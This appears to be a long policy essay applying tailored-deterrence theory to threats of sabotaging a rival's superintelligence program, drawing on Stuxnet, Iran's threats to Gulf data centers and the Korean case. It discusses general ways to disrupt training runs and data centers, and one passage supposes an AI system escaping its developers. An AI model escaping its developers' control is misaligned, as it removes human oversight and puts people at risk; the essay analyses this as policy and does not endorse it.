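A nuclear missile is just as destructive after its owner has shown it in a parade, but a cyberattack usually depends on a software flaw or a stolen password that the victim doesn't know about. If American officials reveal how they would disable a Chinese data center, Chinese engineers can fix the flaw or change the password, but if the officials reveal nothing, Xi Jinping has only their word that they could do it.

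Strategic Command faced a milder version of this problem with long-range strike weapons. The drafters wanted to demonstrate the main ones openly from time to time and keep a "black" component secret. If a secret weapon later became known, other countries would be reminded that they didn't know everything the United States could do. This works when the visible weapons are already frightening. In the AI case, the visible weapons are mostly missiles, and a nuclear-armed rival may doubt that anyone would dare to use them. The rival would find a threat of sabotage easier to believe, but sabotage capabilities are mostly secret.

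How much a government loses by revealing a method depends on how many others it has. Suppose the United States has five independent ways to disable a Chinese training project, each with an even chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97 percent. If Washington reveals one and China blocks it, the remaining four still give a 94 percent chance. But if Washington has only two, losing one this way cuts the chance from 75 to 50 percent, which is below the 62.5 percent needed in the earlier illustration to restrain a leader who prizes supremacy.

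China wouldn't know how many methods were left, so a government with one remaining could pretend to have four, but a suspicious rival would consider that it might be bluffing. The methods are also unlikely to be fully independent, because engineers who trace an intrusion to one supplier's software will check everything else they bought from that supplier.

### A declaration, a private warning or a demonstration

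A general declaration gives away no secrets. The president could announce that the United States can and will stop certain AI projects. Investors and engineers would hear it as well as the rival's leader, and it could come years before any crisis. But a declaration that reveals nothing is easy to dismiss as talk. Complying would also be humiliating, because the world would see the rival's leader obey. And if a rival pursued such a project anyway and the United States did nothing, people would take its next warning less seriously.

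A private warning makes it easier for the leader to comply. An American envoy could name a particular laboratory, describe what it was doing and explain what would happen if it continued. Xi could then stop the work without admitting that anyone had threatened him. But the envoy would have to show some evidence, and Chinese counterintelligence officers would use it to look for the source. Xi might also find a private threat less believable, because Washington could back down with few people knowing. Allies who later learned of the threat could suspect a secret bargain. The sender also can't count on privacy, since President George H. W. Bush's 1991 letter to Saddam Hussein was public within a week.

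The new incident channel may be poorly suited to private warnings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a way to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, but Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. A Chinese official might accept a call about an AI system that had escaped its developers, but not one about a laboratory that was working as planned. Using the channel for threats could also make both sides slower to answer when there was a real accident.

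Unofficial talks are another channel. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The talks have produced three reports on terminology. Participants can find out how the other side understands a phrase before a government uses it in a warning, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

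A demonstration backs the message with evidence. American operators could interrupt a Chinese training run for an hour and then tell Beijing they had done it, but they probably couldn't use the same method again. Too small an interruption might look like an ordinary fault, and a larger one might look like the start of a war. China could retaliate in either case once Washington admitted responsibility. It would be safer to disable a similar data center in the United States while foreign observers watched. This would show them that the attack could work, but not that American operators could get into a Chinese facility.

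Washington could combine these options by publishing a general policy, discussing particular projects in private, and saving demonstrations for a rival that ignored both. The hardest part would be writing a public policy that didn't alarm everyone else.

### How an American announcement would sound

MAIM's proponents called in TIME for a public threat of retaliation, and wanted Washington to back it with stronger cyberattack capabilities and closer surveillance of rival programs. They also called for tighter chip controls and measures to maintain America's competitive edge.

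They are right that a policy nobody has heard of can't deter anyone. They also wrote that Xi or Vladimir Putin could be expected to threaten sabotage if an American project came close to building a self-improving superintelligence. A Chinese reader of the whole article would see that its logic applies to both countries. An official American announcement would probably leave that part out.

Without it, Beijing would hear that China must not attempt what American companies openly say they are attempting. China's commerce ministry has already accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", in reply to a much milder complaint about copying models. A threat of sabotage would seem to confirm the accusation. It could also persuade Xi that superintelligence was more valuable than he had thought, since the Americans would risk a conflict over it.

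The wording would also cause trouble. The White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", so its warning against superintelligence projects could cover a program for reading hospital scans. A Chinese translator might not know what American officials meant.

Beijing would also interpret the announcement in light of what other Americans have proposed. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who works at the Center for a New American Security, has said that US agencies should start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI, including military strikes on its data centers. Although Stokes wasn't announcing a policy, remarks like these would make an official threat more believable and give Chinese planners a reason to prepare for the worst version of it.

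Allied governments would want to know whether "rival" included them. If it did, the United States would be threatening countries it has promised to defend. If it didn't, American companies could move their most sensitive work to an allied country, and China might treat the host as part of the American program. A British or French minister would then have to ask whether the United States would defend British or French data centers against the kind of sabotage it had just declared legitimate.

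American companies would be in a similar position. Arnold thinks it is safe to assume that China watches OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as government laboratories. If Washington declared that automating AI research was grounds for sabotage, it would give Beijing a justification for attacking them. The companies would want government protection, and they might stop publishing how much of their research AI does, because the figures could be used against them. Foreign governments would then find it harder to judge how close the Americans were to a red line.

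A reciprocal declaration would sound fairer. The president could say that no country, including the United States, should fully automate AI research without inspections, and that others may act against any country that does. Xi would have more reason to believe that the restraint was meant for both sides. But the president would be conceding that China had a right to sabotage American laboratories. It is hard to imagine an administration that has promised to win the AI race doing that.

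### What governments have said so far

In 2025 and 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage another country's AI program to keep it from gaining a decisive lead, though some may have done so privately. In public, officials have mostly complained about each other's conduct, restricted trade or called for cooperation.

Chinese officials have objected to the race itself. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI and that rivalry should not dominate it (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). After the September summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and to join China in installing "guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026). Neither official said what China would do if the United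 States pressed ahead.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, came closer to a threat when he told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao was not announcing government policy, and the means he described for denying others dominance were China's own progress and its open-source models, not sabotage.

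American agencies have been blunter, but their September advisory dealt with theft and did not set a limit on what China may build. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the same technique. Beijing's threat of countermeasures in November concerned chip export rules.

Iran has gone furthest, by threatening AI data centers with physical attack. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE, an AI complex under construction in Abu Dhabi with American partners, could be next. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the video included a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. The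 map showed that Iran had good intelligence, and the March attacks had shown that it was willing to strike.

Iran repeated the threat in the fall. In October its state broadcaster, PressTV, warned in *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) that further American attacks could endanger data centers and undersea cables across the region. At the end of November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, told CNN that if the United States attacked again, Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying that no American family's investments would escape.

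Rezaei was trying to deter air strikes on Iran, and he threatened AI investments because he thought Americans valued them. His threats are therefore no precedent for stopping a rival's AI program, but they show how a government can fit a message to its audience. He spoke to an American network about something its viewers care about, but he claimed too much. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that he offered no evidence that Iran could do such damage, and that much of the American AI industry is far from the Gulf. A threat to a few named sites would have been easier to believe.

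The clearest recorded response came from the UAE, which hosts the data centers. It had planned a single ten-square-mile campus, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. People familiar with the project told Reuters that later phases will probably be spread across the country, and that officials are considering air defenses and underground construction. The Emirati company leading the project said work was progressing as planned. Officials had begun their review soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states, so the attacks probably influenced them more than the video did.

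If the UAE moves and buries the complex's data centers, Iran will find them harder to threaten. That work takes years, though, and Iran can keep threatening the exposed ones in the meantime. A government that revealed a flaw in a rival's software might lose its threat within days, because the rival could fix the flaw.

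## Judging whether the strategy works and when to stop relying on it

In the last step of US Strategic Command's method, planners carry out the strategy and watch how the adversary responds. An invasion proves that deterrence has failed, but peace is harder to interpret, because the threat may have worked or the adversary may never have meant to attack.

During the Cold War, American analysts relied on damage expectancy, the amount of damage they expected US weapons to do to their targets. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency considered such calculations largely irrelevant to deterring terrorists and small hostile states. Even with the Soviet Union, analysts could not use them to tell whether its leaders wanted to attack.

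An adversary's inaction can be weak evidence that a threat worked, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose planners think a threat is equally likely to be useless or effective, and that an effective threat stops nine out of ten adversaries who would otherwise act. If they thought this adversary had an 80 percent chance of acting within a year without the threat, a year of inaction raises their confidence that the threat is effective from 50 to 82 percent. If they put that chance at only 20 percent, their confidence rises to just 55 percent. Specialists disagree about whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence at all, so Chinese restraint would be weak evidence that American threats work.

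American planners might not know whether China had shown restraint. An invading army is easy to see, but a laboratory could automate its research without any outsider noticing. A year with no sign of such a project could mean that China had held back or that it had hidden the work well.

Sabotage has more visible results, but people can interpret those in different ways too. *Stuxnet and Strategy* (Milevski, 2011) reports that the Stuxnet attack destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran's production of lightly enriched uranium still rose somewhat over the same period because its engineers ran the plant more efficiently. An official could have judged the attack a success by the number of centrifuges destroyed or a failure by the amount of uranium produced. The right comparison is with what Iran would have produced without the attack, which nobody could observe.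 Milevski also saw no sign that Iran's leaders wanted the program any less.

### How DAPSE tests a plan

The later steps of DAPSE, the 2007 planning tool, are meant to catch mistakes before a strategy goes into effect. In step four, planners take their list of things that might change the adversary's mind and test each item as a hypothesis, using Richard Heuer's method of competing hypotheses. They rate how reliable each piece of evidence is, how strongly it supports or contradicts each hypothesis, and how well it tells the hypotheses apart. News that China had bought more chips would rate poorly on telling them apart, because a leader would buy chips whether he wanted growth, safety or supremacy.

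As an example, DAPSE's designers asked whether Western concessions, such as aid or lighter sanctions, would discourage North Korean missile tests. Chesser reports that they compared a list of North Korean provocations since 1950 with a list of concessions since 1985. They found a cycle in which concessions followed provocations and then led to more of them, and concluded that concessions were unlikely to work. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because Western governments may have offered concessions mainly when tensions were high, and more provocations might have followed anyway.

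In step five, planners use several models to produce a range of possible futures, much as forecasters map where a hurricane might come ashore. They then look for measures that would do reasonably well in most of those futures, even if another measure would do better in the most likely one. Much earlier, RAND analysts Arquilla and Davis (1992), in *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, urged American officials to routinely use several models of an opponent's reasoning.

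The following table applies the idea to an AI race. The numbers are invented chances, in percent, that a rival leader would hold back.

| Measure | Leader mainly wants growth | Leader mainly fears domination | Leader wants supremacy for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten sabotage | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Offer verified mutual limits | 85 | 70 | 5 |
| Do both | 80 | 60 | 30 |

Planners who were sure that the leader feared domination would offer limits and make no threats. If they were wrong and the leader wanted supremacy for its own sake, the chance of restraint would be only 5 percent. Combining limits with threats works slightly less well on the first two leaders, but the chance of restraint never falls below 30 percent.

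In step six, planners put the chosen measure back into the matrix of the adversary's options, because an adversary who hears about the measure faces a different decision. For example, an American threat of sabotage might make superintelligence look more valuable to a Chinese leader.

### The Tailored Deterrence Strategy in Korea

In October 2013 the defense chiefs of the United States and South Korea endorsed a joint "Tailored Deterrence Strategy" against North Korea's nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It covered the main ways the allies thought North Korea might threaten or use these weapons, in peacetime and in war. The allies signed a revised version in November 2023, after North Korea's arsenal had grown much larger and more varied. They have published only a general description of each version.

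In the decade between the two versions, North Korea did not invade the South or use a nuclear weapon. But it carried out three more nuclear tests, two in 2016 and one in 2017, and first tested an intercontinental-range missile in July 2017. In 2022 it passed a law allowing it to use nuclear weapons first.

The record does not show whether the strategy worked. A supporter can say it achieved its purpose, which was to stop North Korea from using its weapons. A skeptic can answer that North Korea had not invaded in the 60 years before 2013 either, and that Kim Jong Un had little reason to start a war he would probably lose.

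The record of smaller attacks is also hard to interpret. In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and shelled an island, killing four people. It carried out nothing as deadly against the South in the decade after 2013. But Kim Jong Un had succeeded his father in December 2011, and after the 2010 attacks South Korea had promised to retaliate more forcefully in future, so the new strategy may have contributed little to the change.

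Planners may also disagree about which acts count as failures. In February 2017 assassins killed Kim's half-brother at an airport in Malaysia with VX, a nerve agent, and the US government held North Korea responsible. The assassins used a chemical weapon, but the victim was North Korean and the attack took place far from the Korean peninsula.

The Korean record is discouraging for MAIM, whose proponents want to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. The allies may have deterred North Korea from using its nuclear weapons, but years of sanctions and warnings failed to stop it from building them. The comparison isn't exact, because the United States never bombed North Korea's nuclear sites, whereas MAIM relies on attacks or the threat of them.

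### Comparing many cases

Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) is a statistical study of 58 cases in which one state tried to protect another from a threatened attack. Deterrence worked better when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory, and when the defender answered firmness with firmness and concessions with concessions. Defenders who had backed down in the past, or who had refused to compromise at all, did worse.

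These results depend on identifying successes correctly. Two other political scientists, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, re-examined a similar list of cases in 1990 and rejected most of them. In many, they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had planned to attack or that the supposed defender had tried to prevent it. Counting such cases as successes overstates how well deterrence works.

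*What Deters and Why*, a broader RAND study by Mazarr, Chan, Demus and colleagues (2018), grouped the conditions for successful deterrence under the aggressor's motivation, the clarity of the defender's message and the credibility of its threat. Michael Mazarr described 12 key variables in a talk summarized by NSI (2018), a research company. According to the table of contents listed by RAND (2018), the team checked its framework against cases of American efforts to protect other countries since 1945 and looked more closely at several, including Berlin and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

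The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018) reports that, for the Baltic countries, the team recommended continued diplomacy and better communication between NATO and Russia, along with military capabilities that would show how serious the American commitment was. An earlier RAND summary, *Deterring Regional Aggressors in the Post-Cold War Era* (Nichiporuk, Arquilla and colleagues, 1995), warned that regional leaders are hard to deter if they expect to lose power by holding back. Mazarr also thinks people give too much weight to the presence of troops. In another talk, summarized in NSI's *What Deters and Why in Taiwan, Korea, and the Gray Zone* (2021), he called it only one variable and stressed clear, consistent messages.

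If the warning from Nichiporuk and colleagues also holds for AI, a government should pay attention to a rival's fear of falling behind as well as to its own means of sabotage. But the cases are about armies crossing borders, and none involves a state trying to stop a rival from developing a technology at home. Huth's finding about denying a quick victory probably applies best to AI, since a leader who expects any AI lead to be brief has less reason to take risks to gain one.

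### Larkin's objections

Sean Larkin, a US Air Force colonel who commanded an intelligence analysis group, criticized the doctrine in *The Limits of Tailored Deterrence* (2011). He thought it rested on two false assumptions: that the United States can reliably work out how an adversary will decide, and that it can decisively influence the decision.

His case against both comes largely from psychology. Analysts tend to assume that a foreign government thinks as their own does, and to see a central plan behind what may be accidents or local decisions. Officials tend to overestimate their influence over others, so when an adversary holds back, they are quick to believe that their threat was the reason. The adversary's leader has biases too, and may not see that an unwelcome warning contradicts an existing belief. A leader who does see this may doubt the information or its source, or find a new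 reason for the old belief.

Larkin therefore distrusted small, graduated signals. During the Vietnam War, Washington increased its air strikes in steps meant to show North Vietnam's leaders how to avoid worse, but the leaders missed the subtleties. He argued that people can explain away contrary evidence when it arrives in small pieces, but are more likely to reconsider when a lot of it arrives at once. He wanted threats to be simple, open and overwhelming, and reserved for unmistakable attacks on vital American interests.

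This is a serious problem for MAIM's escalating sabotage, because Xi Jinping might never hear that a series of early failures were connected. The overwhelming threat that Larkin preferred would be easy to understand, but hard to believe, because it would mean threatening a nuclear power with a large attack over work in its own laboratories.

Many of Larkin's examples are failures, which leave better evidence than successes do, so his examples can't show how often tailoring goes wrong. He also didn't want to abandon tailoring. He recommended building several models of the adversary's reasoning and asking independent teams to argue the adversary's side, much as DAPSE's designers had proposed.

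The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Getting a Grip on Tailored Deterrence* argues that the doctrine takes American superiority for granted, which can lead officials to take actions that backfire. In an AI race, American officials who were sure of their country's lead might threaten a nearly equal rival, which would respond with threats of its own.

### Ford's three problems and Payne's reply

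Christopher Ford accepts the case for tailoring but thinks governments can't do it precisely. In *A Colloquy on "Tailoring" Nuclear Deterrence* (Ford and Payne, 2026), he describes problems of fidelity, temporality and plurality.

A profile's fidelity is how closely it matches the real adversary. A perfect profile would cover the temperament, habits and beliefs of everyone who mattered to the decision, and no intelligence service can supply that. Some of the profile will be wrong, and planners can't know which part, so they should choose a strategy that works tolerably well against several versions of the adversary. Ford cites a 1974 RAND study that tested American nuclear forces against four different sets of assumptions about how Soviet leaders made decisions.

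The problem of temporality is that adversaries change faster than arsenals. A new leader may fear different things, and a sitting leader's fears may change too. After the Cold War, the United States cut its arsenal and much of its nuclear industry to suit a friendlier world. It could once make 1,000 to 2,000 plutonium weapon cores a year, while the two production lines now planned would make 80. It can add weapons fairly quickly today only because earlier officials kept some retired warheads they didn't need at the time.

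Plurality means facing several adversaries with only one arsenal, which Ford compares to a suit that has to fit several people. The adversaries also react to one another, so the effects of any change are harder to predict.

As a remedy, Ford proposes "supersufficiency", a larger and more flexible arsenal than any current profile seems to require, backed by spare production capacity. The surplus would cover mistakes in the profile, changes in the adversary and new adversaries. It would also be expensive, and other countries might see it as a threat. *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021), from the Dutch research center HCSS, warns that policies based on military capabilities can set off an arms race or a spiral toward war if they neglect why states choose to fight.

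Keith Payne agrees that nobody can know an adversary completely, but replies that the practical aim is to make fewer mistakes than a planner who assumes every rational leader thinks alike. Governments already make large decisions on incomplete knowledge, such as estimates of how many warheads Russia has. He adds that studying an adversary closely can reveal that deterrence won't work while there is still time to try something else.

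Payne's reply is reasonable, but nobody can count the mistakes that tailoring has prevented. A detailed profile can also make its authors too confident, as one may have done before the Cuban missile crisis. Tailoring is more likely to reduce mistakes if planners treat the profile as one guess among several.

### The same problems in an AI race

Ford's three problems are all worse in an AI race. American analysts had decades to study what Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons, whose effects were known. Xi has said little in public about superintelligence, and nobody has built it, so he may not have a settled view for analysts to discover.

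Any view he does have could also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, no forecaster on the team had given it better than even odds of arriving before 2029. DAPSE's designers thought proper deterrence planning took months. If the forecast is right, a profile begun today could be out of date before planners use it, because an impressive new model might persuade a skeptical leader that the race is worth joining.

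Other researchers, such as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, expect slower effects, which would give planners more time to revise a profile. But a leader may react to the technology before its effects arrive.

Deterrence is also harder with several competitors, because a threat that stops one program can make the others harder to restrain. The United States and China each have several companies near the front, and other governments could join by buying chips or stealing models. Suppose three programs each have a one in three chance of reaching superintelligence first. If a threat persuades one to stop, each of the others has an even chance and more reason to continue.

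Ford's remedy is difficult to apply without warheads to count. One equivalent would be a large supply of ways to sabotage a rival's program. But software flaws can't be stored for decades like warheads, because they are useful only until someone finds and fixes them. Milevski points out that another country's hackers may also discover and use the same flaws. A government would have to keep finding new ones, so its spare capacity would depend more on skilled people than on a stockpile.

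Another equivalent of surplus warheads would be a reserve of computing power for catching up with a rival that pulled ahead. To outsiders, it would look the same as an attempt to win. Surplus warheads can sit unused while each side remains able to retaliate, but as soon as the owner turns on surplus chips, they can run thousands of AI systems that do research.

Ford's idea works better for capabilities that don't speed up the race. A government could train more inspectors than it needs now, develop several independent ways of detecting secret projects, and keep spare equipment for restoring power and communications after an attack. These measures would be useful whether the rival was cautious or reckless, and whichever country or company took the lead.

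### Payne's questions

Payne thinks the most basic limit on deterrence is the adversary's decision space. For a threat to work, leaders must be willing to give up or postpone a goal, even grudgingly, and must feel free to do so. Without that space, a better threat won't help. One of his examples is the island of Melos, which refused to submit to Athens in 416 BC even though the Athenians were far stronger. The Athenians captured the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

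He offers several questions for judging whether to rely on deterrence. A single "no" makes success less likely, and several "no" answers mean another strategy may have to come first. The answers below are for an American government facing a Chinese leader who has decided to seek AI supremacy, which Xi may not have done.

Payne asks whether the government knows whom it has to reach and can reach them reliably. Washington mostly meets this test with China, because the Party can stop any company and the two presidents meet and have set up an incident channel. But China's leader may not know what every laboratory is doing. Beijing would have a harder time meeting the test with the United States, because American companies make many of the decisions and the president may not want to overrule them.

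He also asks whether the adversary understands the red line and fears the threat attached to it. At present the answer is no, because Washington has announced neither the line nor the threat. It could publish a clear definition of fully automated research, but Chinese and American officials might still disagree about whether a particular laboratory had crossed the line.

Whether an adversary believes a threat depends on the threat's size. Chinese leaders would probably believe a threat of small cyberattacks but doubt a threat to bomb their data centers. But small cyberattacks would probably cause only short delays, so the threat of them would not frighten a leader who was determined to win.

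Finally, Payne asks whether the adversary has the space to step back. A leader who wants supremacy for its own sake may be unwilling to, whatever Washington offers, while one who wants it for safety may be willing but feel unable, because stopping alone looks like defeat. Verified limits on the American program could give the second leader room to stop. If Washington won't accept such limits, probably neither leader has the space to step back.

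Taken together, the answers are too weak for Washington to rely on deterrence alone. Better messages could establish the clear red line that is now missing, but they would not help with a leader who has no room to back down.

### If the answers are no

Payne wants governments to prepare for the failure of deterrence while they are still trying to deter. In an AI race, they may have to begin long before they know whether deterrence is working. Suppose protecting a country's power grid takes three years and a rival could automate its research in one year. Even a government that started today would finish two years too late, and waiting for proof that deterrence had failed would make the delay longer.

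One alternative is defense, which would include fixing software flaws, guarding military networks and making nuclear forces harder to find. It needs no agreement with the rival and would also help against other attackers. Its main drawback is that the work would be expensive and never finished, because defenders would have to prepare for methods of attack that a superintelligence might invent. The rival might also suspect that a country protecting itself so thoroughly was getting ready to dominate others.

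Resilience means being able to keep going after an attack succeeds. A government could store spare transformers, keep manual controls in power plants and give its forces ways to communicate without the internet. The main cost is equipment and staff that sit idle most of the time. Resilience also can't stop a rival with better AI from gradually taking a country's markets and allies.

Agreed limits could prevent a dangerous lead from appearing. The main drawback for the United States is that it would have to give up part of its lead and let inspectors into its companies. Limits also need the rival's consent, which a leader who wants supremacy for its own sake is unlikely to give sincerely. Limits are more promising with a leader who is racing out of fear.

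Payne says that when no threat will change the adversary's mind, only "physical control of the opponent" may work. For an AI program, that would mean cutting off its chips, wrecking its computers or destroying its data centers, regardless of what its leader decided. Blocking chips is the least violent option, but it works slowly and doesn't affect chips the rival already has. Attacks could work faster, but the rival might rebuild, and the attacker would then have to strike again. Against China or the United States, the main danger is nuclear war, which could kill far more people than losing the race would.
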